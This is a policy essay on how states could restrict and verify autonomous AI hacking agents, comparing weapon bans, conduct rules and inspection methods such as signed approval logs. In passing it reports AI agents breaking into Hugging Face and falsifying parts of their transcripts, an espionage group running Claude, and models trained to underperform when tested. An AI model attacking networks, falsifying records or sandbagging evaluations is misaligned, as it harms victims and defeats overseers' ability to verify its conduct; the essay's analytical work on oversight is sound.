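Governments could limit hacking agents with two kinds of rule. A weapon-based rule bans or restricts a defined kind of weapon, so a lawyer can examine the agent before launch and decide whether it is lawful. A conduct-based rule forbids or requires certain behaviour whatever tool someone uses, so the lawyer needs to know what people do with the agent and whom it affects. Delegates to the Geneva talks began with a weapon-based rule in mind, while the UN cyber process has so far produced only conduct-based rules.

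### Blinding lasers and the eleven norms

The usual model for banning a weapon is Protocol IV to the CCW, which states adopted in October 1995. Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone, including non-state groups. Article 4's definition of permanent blindness includes a threshold score on an eye chart.

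The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans only lasers designed to blind, so armies kept their laser range-finders and target markers, some of which can damage eyes. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have covered equipment that most modern tanks carry. Article 2 requires the parties to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people with these other lasers, so the standard example of a weapon ban also contains a rule of conduct. The ban itself depends on the purpose of the weapon, which the chair of the Geneva group ruled out as a test for autonomous weapons.

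The eleven norms that the UN's cyber experts recommended in 2015 don't mention any particular weapon. Under three of them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, damage critical infrastructure, or harm computer emergency response teams. The other eight are positive steps states should take, such as sharing information and reporting software flaws.

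The norm on infrastructure covers only activity that is contrary to a state's obligations under international law and "intentionally damages" infrastructure or otherwise impairs its services. If a commander's agent disables a hospital's software supplier and nobody foresaw this, the commander arguably has not damaged anything intentionally, although it is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to impairing a service. The norm therefore covers such accidents poorly, even though they are one of the main dangers that autonomy adds.

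### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want to prohibit some and restrict the rest. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) describe a first tier of weapons and uses that are unlawful in all circumstances, and a second tier of limits on developing and using all others. They point out that this structure suits both a document that restates existing law and one that creates new rules. That probably explains some of its popularity, since a government can support it without conceding that the law needs to change.

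After the review conference in November 2026, its president described the next two years of work in similar terms, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked for a protocol with the same structure. The ICRC wants the first tier to cover unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Russia accepts neither tier as new law. Its delegate told September's preparatory meeting that there was no convincing case for additional bans or restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript.

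The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 shows how far the two designs overlap. It has four prohibitions:

- using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use lawfully for some other reason
- using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "in the circumstances of their use"
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with an autonomous weapon
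- making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully

Only the first and last depend on what the weapon is. The second depends on where and how someone uses it, so the same weapon could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town. The third would apply equally to a rifle. The restrictions that follow, on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, almost all concern use. The draft is a weapon-based rule mainly in that it covers only one class of weapon.

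In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed a ban on systems "designed or used" to be triggered by people, wording that covers both the weapon and the conduct. If states extended this ban to cyber operations, it would hardly affect hacking software, which targets machines. The other prohibition that the ICRC considers most important, on effects that nobody can anticipate, would affect such software a great deal, because a language-model agent often works in a network that its operators have never seen.

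### Three draft rules

The table gives illustrative wording for three rules on autonomous cyber operations and applies each to two cases. The first is NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. In the second, the agent from the air-defence example disables a supplier's service that nobody had named, and a hospital loses its system.

| Rule | Illustrative wording | NotPetya | Air-defence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
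| Ban on software that spreads without limit | States must not develop, transfer or use software that copies itself to systems of its own choosing, unless technical limits set before release restrict where, how far and for how long it spreads. | Breach | No breach if the agent runs on the commander's own servers and never copies itself |
| Ban on autonomous operations against certain targets | States must not let software decide, without the owner's permission, to enter or disrupt nuclear command systems, hospitals or power supplies. | Breach, because it reached hospitals in Kyiv | Unclear. The agent decided to disrupt the supplier, and the hospital lost service as a result |
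| Duty of human approval | A named person must approve each disruptive effect beforehand, knowing which systems it will affect and who depends on them. | Breach, because nobody could have known | Breach, because nobody approved the supplier's outage |

The first rule is weapon-based and the other two are conduct-based. No government appears to have proposed any of them in these words, but scientists, officials and humanitarian organisations have come close.

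In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This resembles a weapon ban because it depends on what the system can do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, included the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure among its examples of what an international agreement might ban. That is close to the first draft rule, but it covers an act as well as a kind of software, and a government could comply by keeping control of the agent.

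Proposals to protect certain targets are older. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested that the United States seek an agreement with other powers not to intrude into nuclear command systems. In *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to put infrastructure essential to public services off limits to malicious cyber activity. He also called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but did not connect this largely weapon-based proposal to his conduct-based rule for cyber operations. South Africa came closer to connecting them in the UN cyber talks, where it was open to a norm on AI-powered operations.

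The ICRC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019) is the published position closest to the duty of approval. It argued for human control and judgement in uses of AI that could seriously affect people's lives, including cyber operations, but did not specify which steps of an operation a person must approve.

Banning only *autonomous* operations against hospitals makes little sense, because a human hacker can do the same harm. The law of war already protects hospitals, and a special ban on autonomous attacks could suggest that other attacks are acceptable. A ban limited to autonomous operations makes more sense for nuclear command systems. Nuclear powers are unlikely to stop spying on one another's systems, but they share an interest in making sure that no software gets in unless a government has decided to take that risk. A power grid can be a lawful target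 in war, so banning all attacks on grids would go beyond existing law, but requiring that a person make the decision to attack would not.

### How well the definitions hold up

The self-spreading software in the first rule is easier to define than an "autonomous cyber weapon", because engineers can observe whether a program copies itself and look for built-in limits. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines is a useful precedent. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or guns must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. States could similarly require an expiry date and a maximum number of copies. Stuxnet had such limits in 2010, so they are technically possible. Governments that conduct cyber operations are also more likely to accept a rule that forbids NotPetya but might permit Stuxnet.

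But this clear definition leaves out most of what language-model agents have done so far. The espionage group GTG-1002 used Claude through Anthropic's service, so the model never had to copy itself to a victim's machine. One agent can disrupt a thousand computers from a single server. If states widened the rule to cover remote operations, it would lose most of the clarity that makes it attractive, because every capable agent can work remotely.

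Conduct-based rules also need definitions, but of targets rather than tools. The UN cyber talks have not agreed on what counts as critical infrastructure. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch, Russia opposed naming sectors such as health care and energy, while Ghana and Fiji said each state must decide for itself what is critical. Delegates then removed the list of sectors from the final report. "Hospital" is a much clearer term, but "nuclear command system" is less clear than it sounds because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that an attack on such shared systems could start a nuclear crisis the attacker did not intend. The commander in the air-defence example might face this problem if the enemy's air-defence network also carries warnings of a nuclear attack.

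How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it describes. Protocol IV has stayed relevant because it describes damage to the human eye, which is the same whatever kind of laser causes it. The scientists' proposal of March 2024 described a level of capability, and models reached it quickly. Two years later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network by itself. It would be hard to argue that a model with that skill could not cause serious financial losses, so a rule based on that threshold would either have stopped its developer or already be unenforced.

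Hospitals and power plants change slowly, so a rule about targets should last much longer. The duty to get approval doesn't depend on a particular technology either, but faster agents make it harder to obey. Governments would then be tempted to reduce approval to a formality while leaving the wording of the rule unchanged.

### Peacetime, criminals and accidents

A weapon ban can apply in peacetime as well as in armed conflict. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or possess chemical weapons. A ban on self-spreading software would be limited to armed conflict only if states adopted it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) without widening its scope.

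The eleven norms were written mainly for peacetime. The most recent broad agreement on wartime is a resolution of the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, held in October 2024. The states party to the Geneva Conventions take part in this conference with the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations. According to its title as given by Digital Watch, the resolution concerns protecting civilians "against potential human costs of ICT [information and communications technology] activities during armed conflict".

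The resolution restates existing duties and applies them to cyber operations. It calls on the parties to a conflict to protect civilians, medical services and humanitarian organisations, and it addresses infrastructure that keeps the internet working across borders. It is not legally binding, although many of the duties it restates are. Because it covers all "ICT activities", it includes operations by a language-model agent, but it does not require a person to approve them. Switzerland and Brazil cited it in the UN cyber talks in July 2025. The resolution shows that governments can agree on whom to protect from cyber operations while disagreeing about whether software is a weapon.

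Neither design binds criminals directly, because treaties and UN norms address states. Governments have to pass laws against the same behaviour at home, and for hacking they largely have. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, both require their parties to make intentional unauthorised access a crime. These conduct-based rules apply whether the intruder types each command or leaves an agent to run unattended.

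A weapon ban could add to criminal law by letting the police act before an attack. The December draft from the GGE on LAWS requires states to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". If a country applied that duty to self-spreading software, it could prosecute the seller of a dangerous program before a buyer used it. It could do little about a program already published for anyone to download.

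Criminal law is weakest on accidents. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to break into Hugging Face, so a law against intentional access does not fit what they did. The ban on limitless spread would not cover the case either, unless the agents had copied themselves. A duty of approval would fit best, if states imposed it on companies as well as armed forces and extended it beyond disruptive effects to cover entering a third party's network. It would make the developer responsible for letting an agent act where nobody had approved it, regardless of intent.

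### The cost to defenders

Security researchers collect malware to learn how to stop it, so a ban on possessing self-spreading software could make their work illegal. An exception in the December draft might help. It lets states keep otherwise forbidden autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and requires states to destroy the weapons afterwards. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar exception. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports criticism of it as a loophole.

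The exception is too loose for software because a limit on quantity restrains nobody when anyone with one copy can make more. It is also too strict, since attackers reuse code and researchers therefore have good reason to keep old samples indefinitely. A better exception would set conditions on how someone stores and handles the program, such as keeping it on a computer with no outside connection.

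The ban on use would restrict defenders less, because they can distribute repairs through ordinary updates, which the owner of a computer has agreed to receive. People have occasionally released worms to repair other people's computers. Welchia, in 2003, was written to remove the Blaster worm and install the missing security update, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

A rule that protects targets such as hospitals could help defenders by keeping attackers away, but careless wording would also stop a hospital's own security software from disconnecting an infected machine. The phrase "without the owner's permission" in the second draft rule prevents this and also protects companies that test a hospital's defences under contract. Export controls on intrusion software caused trouble for such companies for years because the controls described tools and did not mention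 permission. The duty of approval needs a similar exception for routine actions on a defender's own network.

### Voluntary norms and their breaches

The main argument against relying on rules of conduct is that states have already tried them for cyber operations and broken them. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the report containing the eleven norms. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others, including NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility.

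In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the United States and the United Kingdom attributed to North Korea, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut internet connections in Ukraine and disabled remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. The European Union blamed Russia. In December 2023 a group called Predatory Sparrow claimed an attack that put most of Iran's petrol stations out of action. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and neither acknowledged involvement.

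These cases clearly show the harm that the norms were supposed to prevent, but they are less conclusive evidence that the norms were breached. Governments rarely admit responsibility, and the norm on infrastructure covers only acts that already violate international law. Criminals also cause some of the harm. A ransomware gang claimed the cyberattacks that crippled Costa Rica's public services, which the country raised at the UN talks in July 2025. Even so, the record gives hospitals little reason to rely on a voluntary norm for protection.

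Many governments do not want to make the norms binding. Digital Watch reports that Western states wanted to focus on implementing the existing norms, while Russia pressed for legally binding measures and Iran objected to removing text on new norms. Russia and Iran also resisted tying intrusion tools to the existing framework, partly because this might make voluntary norms look like law. States did not even adopt a voluntary checklist of practical steps for applying the norms, leaving it for further discussion.

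Defenders of conduct-based rules can reply that this criticism confuses how a rule is designed with whether it is binding. The law of war's protection of hospitals is a conduct-based rule, and it is fully binding. A weapon ban would also require states to agree on which software it covered, and after twelve years of talks in Geneva they have not decided whether software can be an autonomous weapon. A government accused of using a banned software agent could claim it was a maintenance tool, whereas a government accused of attacking a hospital would find it much harder to deny that the building was a hospital.

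Protocol IV is also a less encouraging precedent than its record suggests. Armies had little need for blinding lasers in 1995, so states gave up little by banning them. Hacking tools are more useful to governments, and even a clear ban can fail when states believe they need the weapon. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

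Yet those withdrawals also show an advantage of banning something clearly defined. The five countries had to give formal notice and defend their decisions in public, whereas a state that breaks a cyber norm can deny involvement. Of the three draft rules, only the ban on software that spreads without limit defines what it prohibits clearly enough to offer a similar advantage, and only if others can trace the software to the state that released it. That is a reason to add this narrow ban to rules on targets and human approval, which would still have to cover most of what hacking agents do.

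## Whether limits on autonomous cyber capabilities could be verified

Even a clear limit on hacking agents would reassure few governments if they could not verify that their rivals obeyed it. Verification in arms control has usually depended on physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

### What an inspector has to achieve

Inspectors have to detect a violation early enough for other governments to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month. It bases this deadline on how long it would take to turn the plutonium into a weapon. The operators of a hacking agent that waits for human approval can remove the approval step by changing a setting, so there may be almost no time between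 the decision to cheat and the violation.

False alarms are a further problem when breaches are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one cyber operation in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that a test catches 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 1% of lawful operations. For every 1,000 operations, the test would raise an average of about ten false alarms and 0.9 genuine ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine, and few governments would accuse a rival on those odds.

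Inspection also must not reveal secrets that the inspected state needs to keep. Unlike a missile, an exploit for an unreported software flaw may stop working after an inspector has seen it, because the inspector's government can get the flaw repaired. That government can also use the exploit itself.

### Counting missiles and counting software

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Every missile had a unique identifier, and each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Satellites photographed the bases between visits. Counting worked because missiles are large and slow to build, and they can't be copied the way software can. A government hiding 50 extra missiles would also have had to hide the factories, transport and crews they required.

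In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) doubted that anyone could count virtual weapons that their owner can keep regenerating. The total would also mean little, because many hacking tools work only against one particular system, so two countries with 100 tools each could have very different strengths.

Inspecting networks for banned software would be extremely intrusive. People can write malware almost anywhere, so a government would have to open all its networks to inspectors, who would learn where those networks are weak. Borghard and Lonergan considered spying as an alternative, since satellites did much of the monitoring in the Cold War. But a cyber spy has to break into a network, unlike a satellite, which takes pictures from a distance. A government that finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance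 or preparing an attack, and may respond as if it were being attacked.

In 2017, Vignard similarly thought it might be nearly impossible to determine whether code is "militarized", and she found it hard to imagine states or companies letting inspectors read their code.

Some writers, including Burgers and Robinson in *Keep Dreaming* (2018), think these problems make cyber arms control unviable as a policy. *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause*, published in The National Interest, counters that nuclear verification once looked just as daunting. US aircraft carrying radiological sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but better sensors led to agreements only once people had new ideas about how to structure those agreements. The 1963 test ban, for example, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were much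 harder to detect.

This history suggests choosing limits that can be checked using evidence someone can collect. The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) similarly argued that the prospects for arms control depend on what governments want to control.

### Five places to look for a breach

Suppose states agreed not to field any agent that causes destructive effects without human approval. Inspectors could look for evidence in five places.

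| Where | What an inspector could see | What the inspected state would risk | How mature the method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | The number of chips, their power use and the size of a training run | The location and capacity of its data centres, and commercial secrets | Inspectors could count chips now if a state let them in. Monitoring that protects secrets is mostly at the research stage. |
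| Model weights | Whether the model is the declared one, and how well it hacks in tests | Theft of the model | Fingerprinting a file is routine. Testing a model whose owner wants to deceive the tester is unreliable. |
| Deployment hardware | Network traffic, and whether a lock blocks commands that nobody approved | Its targets, its tools and its access to foreign networks | Owners routinely monitor their own networks. There seems to be no public case of rival states doing this to each other's hacking units. |
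| Operation logs | Who approved which effect, and when | A nearly complete account of its operations | The cryptography is mature, but its use between rival armed forces is untested. |
| Victims' networks | The damage, any code left behind and sometimes who was responsible | A false accusation that it can disprove only by revealing secrets | Attribution is well developed but often slow. No reliable test for human approval exists. |

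### Training hardware and model weights

Recent research on verification focuses on large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some built into AI chips, some in separate devices and some relying on people, such as whistleblower programmes. In one method, a device records traffic between the computers, and inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work. If a company trained a new model but claimed its chips were answering customers' questions, the repeated work should not match the record. Much of this equipment has yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

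Checks on training runs could help enforce a limit on their size. They would do very little to enforce a rule requiring human approval, because the same training run can produce a model for a supervised agent or an unsupervised one. Someone breaking the rule could also skip training and download an open-weight model, which would be only months behind the best closed models.

Inspecting the model's weights would be more direct. An inspector could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, to check that the weights match the declared model, and could also test how well the model hacks. But engineers normally put the approval step in the software around the model, so agents that follow the rule and agents that break it could use identical weights. A party that wanted to cheat could also declare one model and use another, or train a model to perform badly when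 it detects a test.

### Deployment hardware and logs

Engineers can build the approval step into hardware. Many US nuclear weapons have locks that prevent detonation until someone enters a code. An armed force could similarly send every destructive command through a device that forwards it only if an officer has digitally signed it, and inspectors could examine the device.

Inspection would provide good evidence about the machines inspected but not about others. A hacking agent needs so little computing power that a cheat could run an undeclared one on a few rented servers abroad. Verification methods designed for large-scale computing would probably miss it.

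Logs are the only one of the five places where an inspector could see the approval itself. A workable system might operate as follows:

1. A program separate from the agent records each proposed effect, the systems it would touch, the officer's signature and the time.
2. The program computes a hash of each entry that also incorporates the previous hash, so nobody can change an old entry without changing every later hash.
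3. The state regularly deposits the latest hash with a neutral body. The hash does not reveal the entries, but it commits the state to them.
4. If a hospital later loses its system, the state discloses the relevant entry, and inspectors check that it matches a hash deposited before the outage.

Web browsers rely on similar public logs to catch wrongly issued security certificates, so the mathematics is well tested. Vignard suggested that distributed ledgers such as blockchain, which use the same principle, might help with verification.

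The hashes show only that nobody has changed the record since the deposit. Someone trying to cheat could leave an operation out of the log, let a program hold the officer's signing key, or have the officer sign hundreds of requests without reading them. The agent must not write the log itself, because it might falsify it, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of some of their transcripts.

A government that discloses the entry to prove that a human approved the operation also admits responsibility for it. Most governments accused of sabotage in peacetime would prefer to remain under suspicion. The method is more promising in an open war, where the commander in the air-defence example might admit to disabling the command network and want to show that nobody intended to harm the hospital.

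### What victims can find

Investigators who examine a damaged network may find malware, traces of the attacker's servers and code they recognise from earlier attacks. This evidence is sometimes enough to attribute the attack to a state. It rarely shows whether a person approved the damage, because the command that erases a server is the same either way. Unusual speed is a clue that an autonomous agent acted, but operators can slow an agent down, and human hackers have long used scripts to work quickly.

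In the best-documented cases, the evidence of autonomy came from systems the attackers used, which victims would not normally be able to inspect. Anthropic used activity on its own service to work out how GTG-1002 divided its labour, and Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server.

Autonomy is easier to judge in self-contained malware than in a language-model agent. Stuxnet's code contained its trigger conditions, so analysts could read what would make it act. A language-model agent's decisions are usually computed on the attacker's machines, where the victim can't inspect them. Victims would therefore find it much easier to detect violations of a ban on software that spreads without limit than violations of a rule requiring human approval. Outsiders can observe unlimited spread, as they could the nuclear tests banned by the 1963 treaty.

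Borghard and Lonergan pointed out that a victim that identifies the culprit must also convince the treaty's other parties, some of which cannot check the evidence themselves. If the breach is discovered long after it happened, a response will also do less to deter the next one.

Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, have looked for methods better suited to networks. Their *Verification in Cyberspace* (2019) recommended starting from features of computer systems that inspectors can measure. They later proposed that states keep tamper-resistant records of their network connections, so that a state wrongly accused of an attack could show it was not involved. Such records could reduce false accusations, but they would not catch a state that attacks through computers in another country.

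*ExTRUST* (2023) describes a system in which governments compare their secret stocks of exploits in encrypted form and learn only which flaws they have in common. They could then have those flaws repaired and lose little, since none of them had exclusive use of them. The system is a research prototype and cannot detect exploits that a government leaves out, but it shows that some checks are possible without any government revealing its whole arsenal.

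### Physical weapons have the same problem

Autonomy is a software property in drones too. A drone that asks its operator before firing can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested addressing this with intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical characteristics or behaviour, and controls on computing hardware.

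The first of those alternatives works much better for drones than for hacking agents. States could ban a type of drone by size, range or payload without having to determine what its software does. Investigators can recover a computer from a drone's wreckage, and a drone that keeps choosing targets while its radio link is jammed probably has no operator. Hacking agents leave fewer such clues, and their owners can delete the ones they do leave.

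Whether limits on cyber agents are a different kind of verification problem from limits on drones depends on the rule. A limit on numbers or possession is, because inspectors have no object to count and the owner can make a new copy of an agent in minutes. A requirement for human approval is harder to verify for agents than for drones, but the problem is of the same kind, because the best evidence in both cases is in the owner's software and records. Governments that reject this requirement for cyber operations as unverifiable would have to explain why they accept it for drones. The Geneva group made verification harder for both when it cut traceability from its report.

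States have also accepted bans without verification. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons provides for no inspections. Negotiators failed to agree on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. A ban without inspections is much safer when governments have little use for the weapon, which is not true of hacking tools.

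### Declarations, outside evaluators and shared tests

Borghard and Lonergan recommended confidence-building measures as a more realistic form of cooperation. These measures help rivals understand each other's conduct but don't prove that anyone is obeying a rule.

The easiest measure to adopt is a public declaration of who must approve a destructive cyber effect and what that person must know beforehand. Other governments could not check that the declaring government follows this policy, but its own officers and lawyers would have a standard to cite, and a whistleblower would have a specific breach to report. A vague promise of "human involvement" would be much less useful, because almost any procedure would satisfy it.

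Outside evaluators can find out more if the owner gives them access. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR learned why OpenAI's agents had attacked, which no victim could have found out. But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident and wanted it explained. A military unit would be far less willing to show a foreign evaluator its current operations. An evaluator from its own country or an ally is more plausible, but a rival would have less reason to trust the result.

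Shared test results require less trust. The UK and US testing bodies jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, and they didn't need China's permission because anyone can download its weights. Governments could also agree on common exercises for closed models and exchange the scores. The scores would indicate what an agent might be able to do, but not whether anyone supervises it.

Testing also needs money and staff. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. China has no single equivalent, and several ministries and agencies share oversight.

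### The US and Chinese incident channel

A hotline can stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack, though it cannot verify that either is following a rule. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the White House announced that they had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement but used the term AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported.

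Little had visibly come of the channel by late November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still described the channel as something the US and China had agreed to set up, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

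Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. There appears to be no public account of that meeting or of either side using the channel.

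The channel would also depend on companies telling their governments what has gone wrong. Lee and Hedlin observed that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators either. Companies may also be slow to discover incidents themselves. OpenAI took days to notice the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic took months to find its earliest break-ins. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, a hotline could not have carried a warning during that time.

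Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the first AI dialogue, are economic officials. They might be suited to handling an alert about a company's runaway agent, but the armed forces, which have their own contacts, would handle one about a military agent. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In Shanghai later that month, they reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Regular reviews like these would be a useful model for cyber operations, although an operator, unlike a captain who can see another ship, often cannot tell whose agent is in a network.

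After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This broader promise resembles the duty of human approval, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

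## Military AI declarations and resolutions as another home

The promise Bessent described was about military operations in general, so it could cover a hacking agent without anyone deciding whether the agent is a weapon. Since 2023 governments have agreed on several texts with the same advantage. They are about "military AI" or "AI in the military domain", which includes planning software and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. None is legally binding.

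### Where the texts came from

The United States wrote the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and presented it on 16 February 2023 at the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague. It contains ten measures that endorsing states promise to apply in their armed forces. The United States revised the text later that year. In November, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported 47 endorsing states, and a year later there were 58. Experts from these states meet to share practices and help one another apply the measures, according to UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

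The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM. The summit in The Hague produced a "Call to Action", the one in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" in September 2024, and the one in A Coruña, Spain, produced a list of 20 principles in February 2026.

The Dutch and South Korean governments also lead a yearly resolution in the UN General Assembly, beginning with resolution 79/239 in December 2024. That resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General based on states' written views, and Guterres published it in June 2025. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026. The First Committee adopted a third resolution on 30 October 2026. Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The full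 Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

| Text | What it covers | Main provision on people or procedure | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Military AI capabilities", including tasks "purely in the digital realm" | Armed forces use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" | 58 states by late 2024, without Russia or China |
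| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | AI in the military domain | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | AI in all military affairs, from operations to logistics | Nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | AI in the military domain | Humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, under clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |
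| Resolution 79/239, 2024, and the 2025 report | AI in the military domain, with the report to focus on areas other than LAWS | International law applies throughout the life of a military AI system | 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | AI in the military domain | A three-day exchange of views | 167 to 5, with the United States among the five |
| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | AI in the military domain | A structured dialogue | 171 in favour |

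### Software without the word "weapon"

The Political Declaration has the most useful wording for anyone who wants to include hacking agents. It never mentions cyber operations, but it defines AI broadly enough to include both applications that control physical systems and those that work only on computers. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include systems for intelligence, decision support and even payroll. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration, so this is good evidence of what its drafters meant. A hacking agent that belongs to an armed force is plainly within that scope, although the Pentagon's own weapons directive exempts it.

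The dispute over what counts as an "attack" also matters less under the Declaration. Paragraph J calls for safeguards against failures, and Steene and Jenks read it as applying to every military AI capability, including those unrelated to attacks. On that reading, it would apply during the weeks when an agent is moving through a network and the rule on proportionality does not yet apply. Unlike the CCW, the Declaration isn't limited to armed conflict. It also covers an agent that only recommends a target to an officer, which the Geneva characterization probably leaves out.

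Resolution 79/239 includes software in a different way. Its sponsors wanted the Secretary-General's report to concentrate on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, presumably to avoid duplicating the Geneva talks. The Geneva group will deal with hacking software if it decides that such software is an autonomous weapon. If it decides otherwise, the software belongs among the resolution's main subjects. On paper this leaves no gap between the two UN processes, but it doesn't oblige any government to raise the subject in either.

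The Declaration's measures are for military organisations, but many governments leave much of their foreign hacking to civilian intelligence services. The Russian officers whom the United States charged over NotPetya worked for military intelligence, so the Declaration would cover an operation like theirs if Russia had endorsed it. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a state-sponsored group but did not link the group to an armed force. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company, not a military organisation.

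The UN deals with civilian AI separately, and governments agree much less about it. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A civilian spy agency that runs a hacking agent on a commercial model could easily fall outside both the military and the civilian texts, because it is not an armed force and its work would not normally be considered AI for development.

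### What the texts require of people

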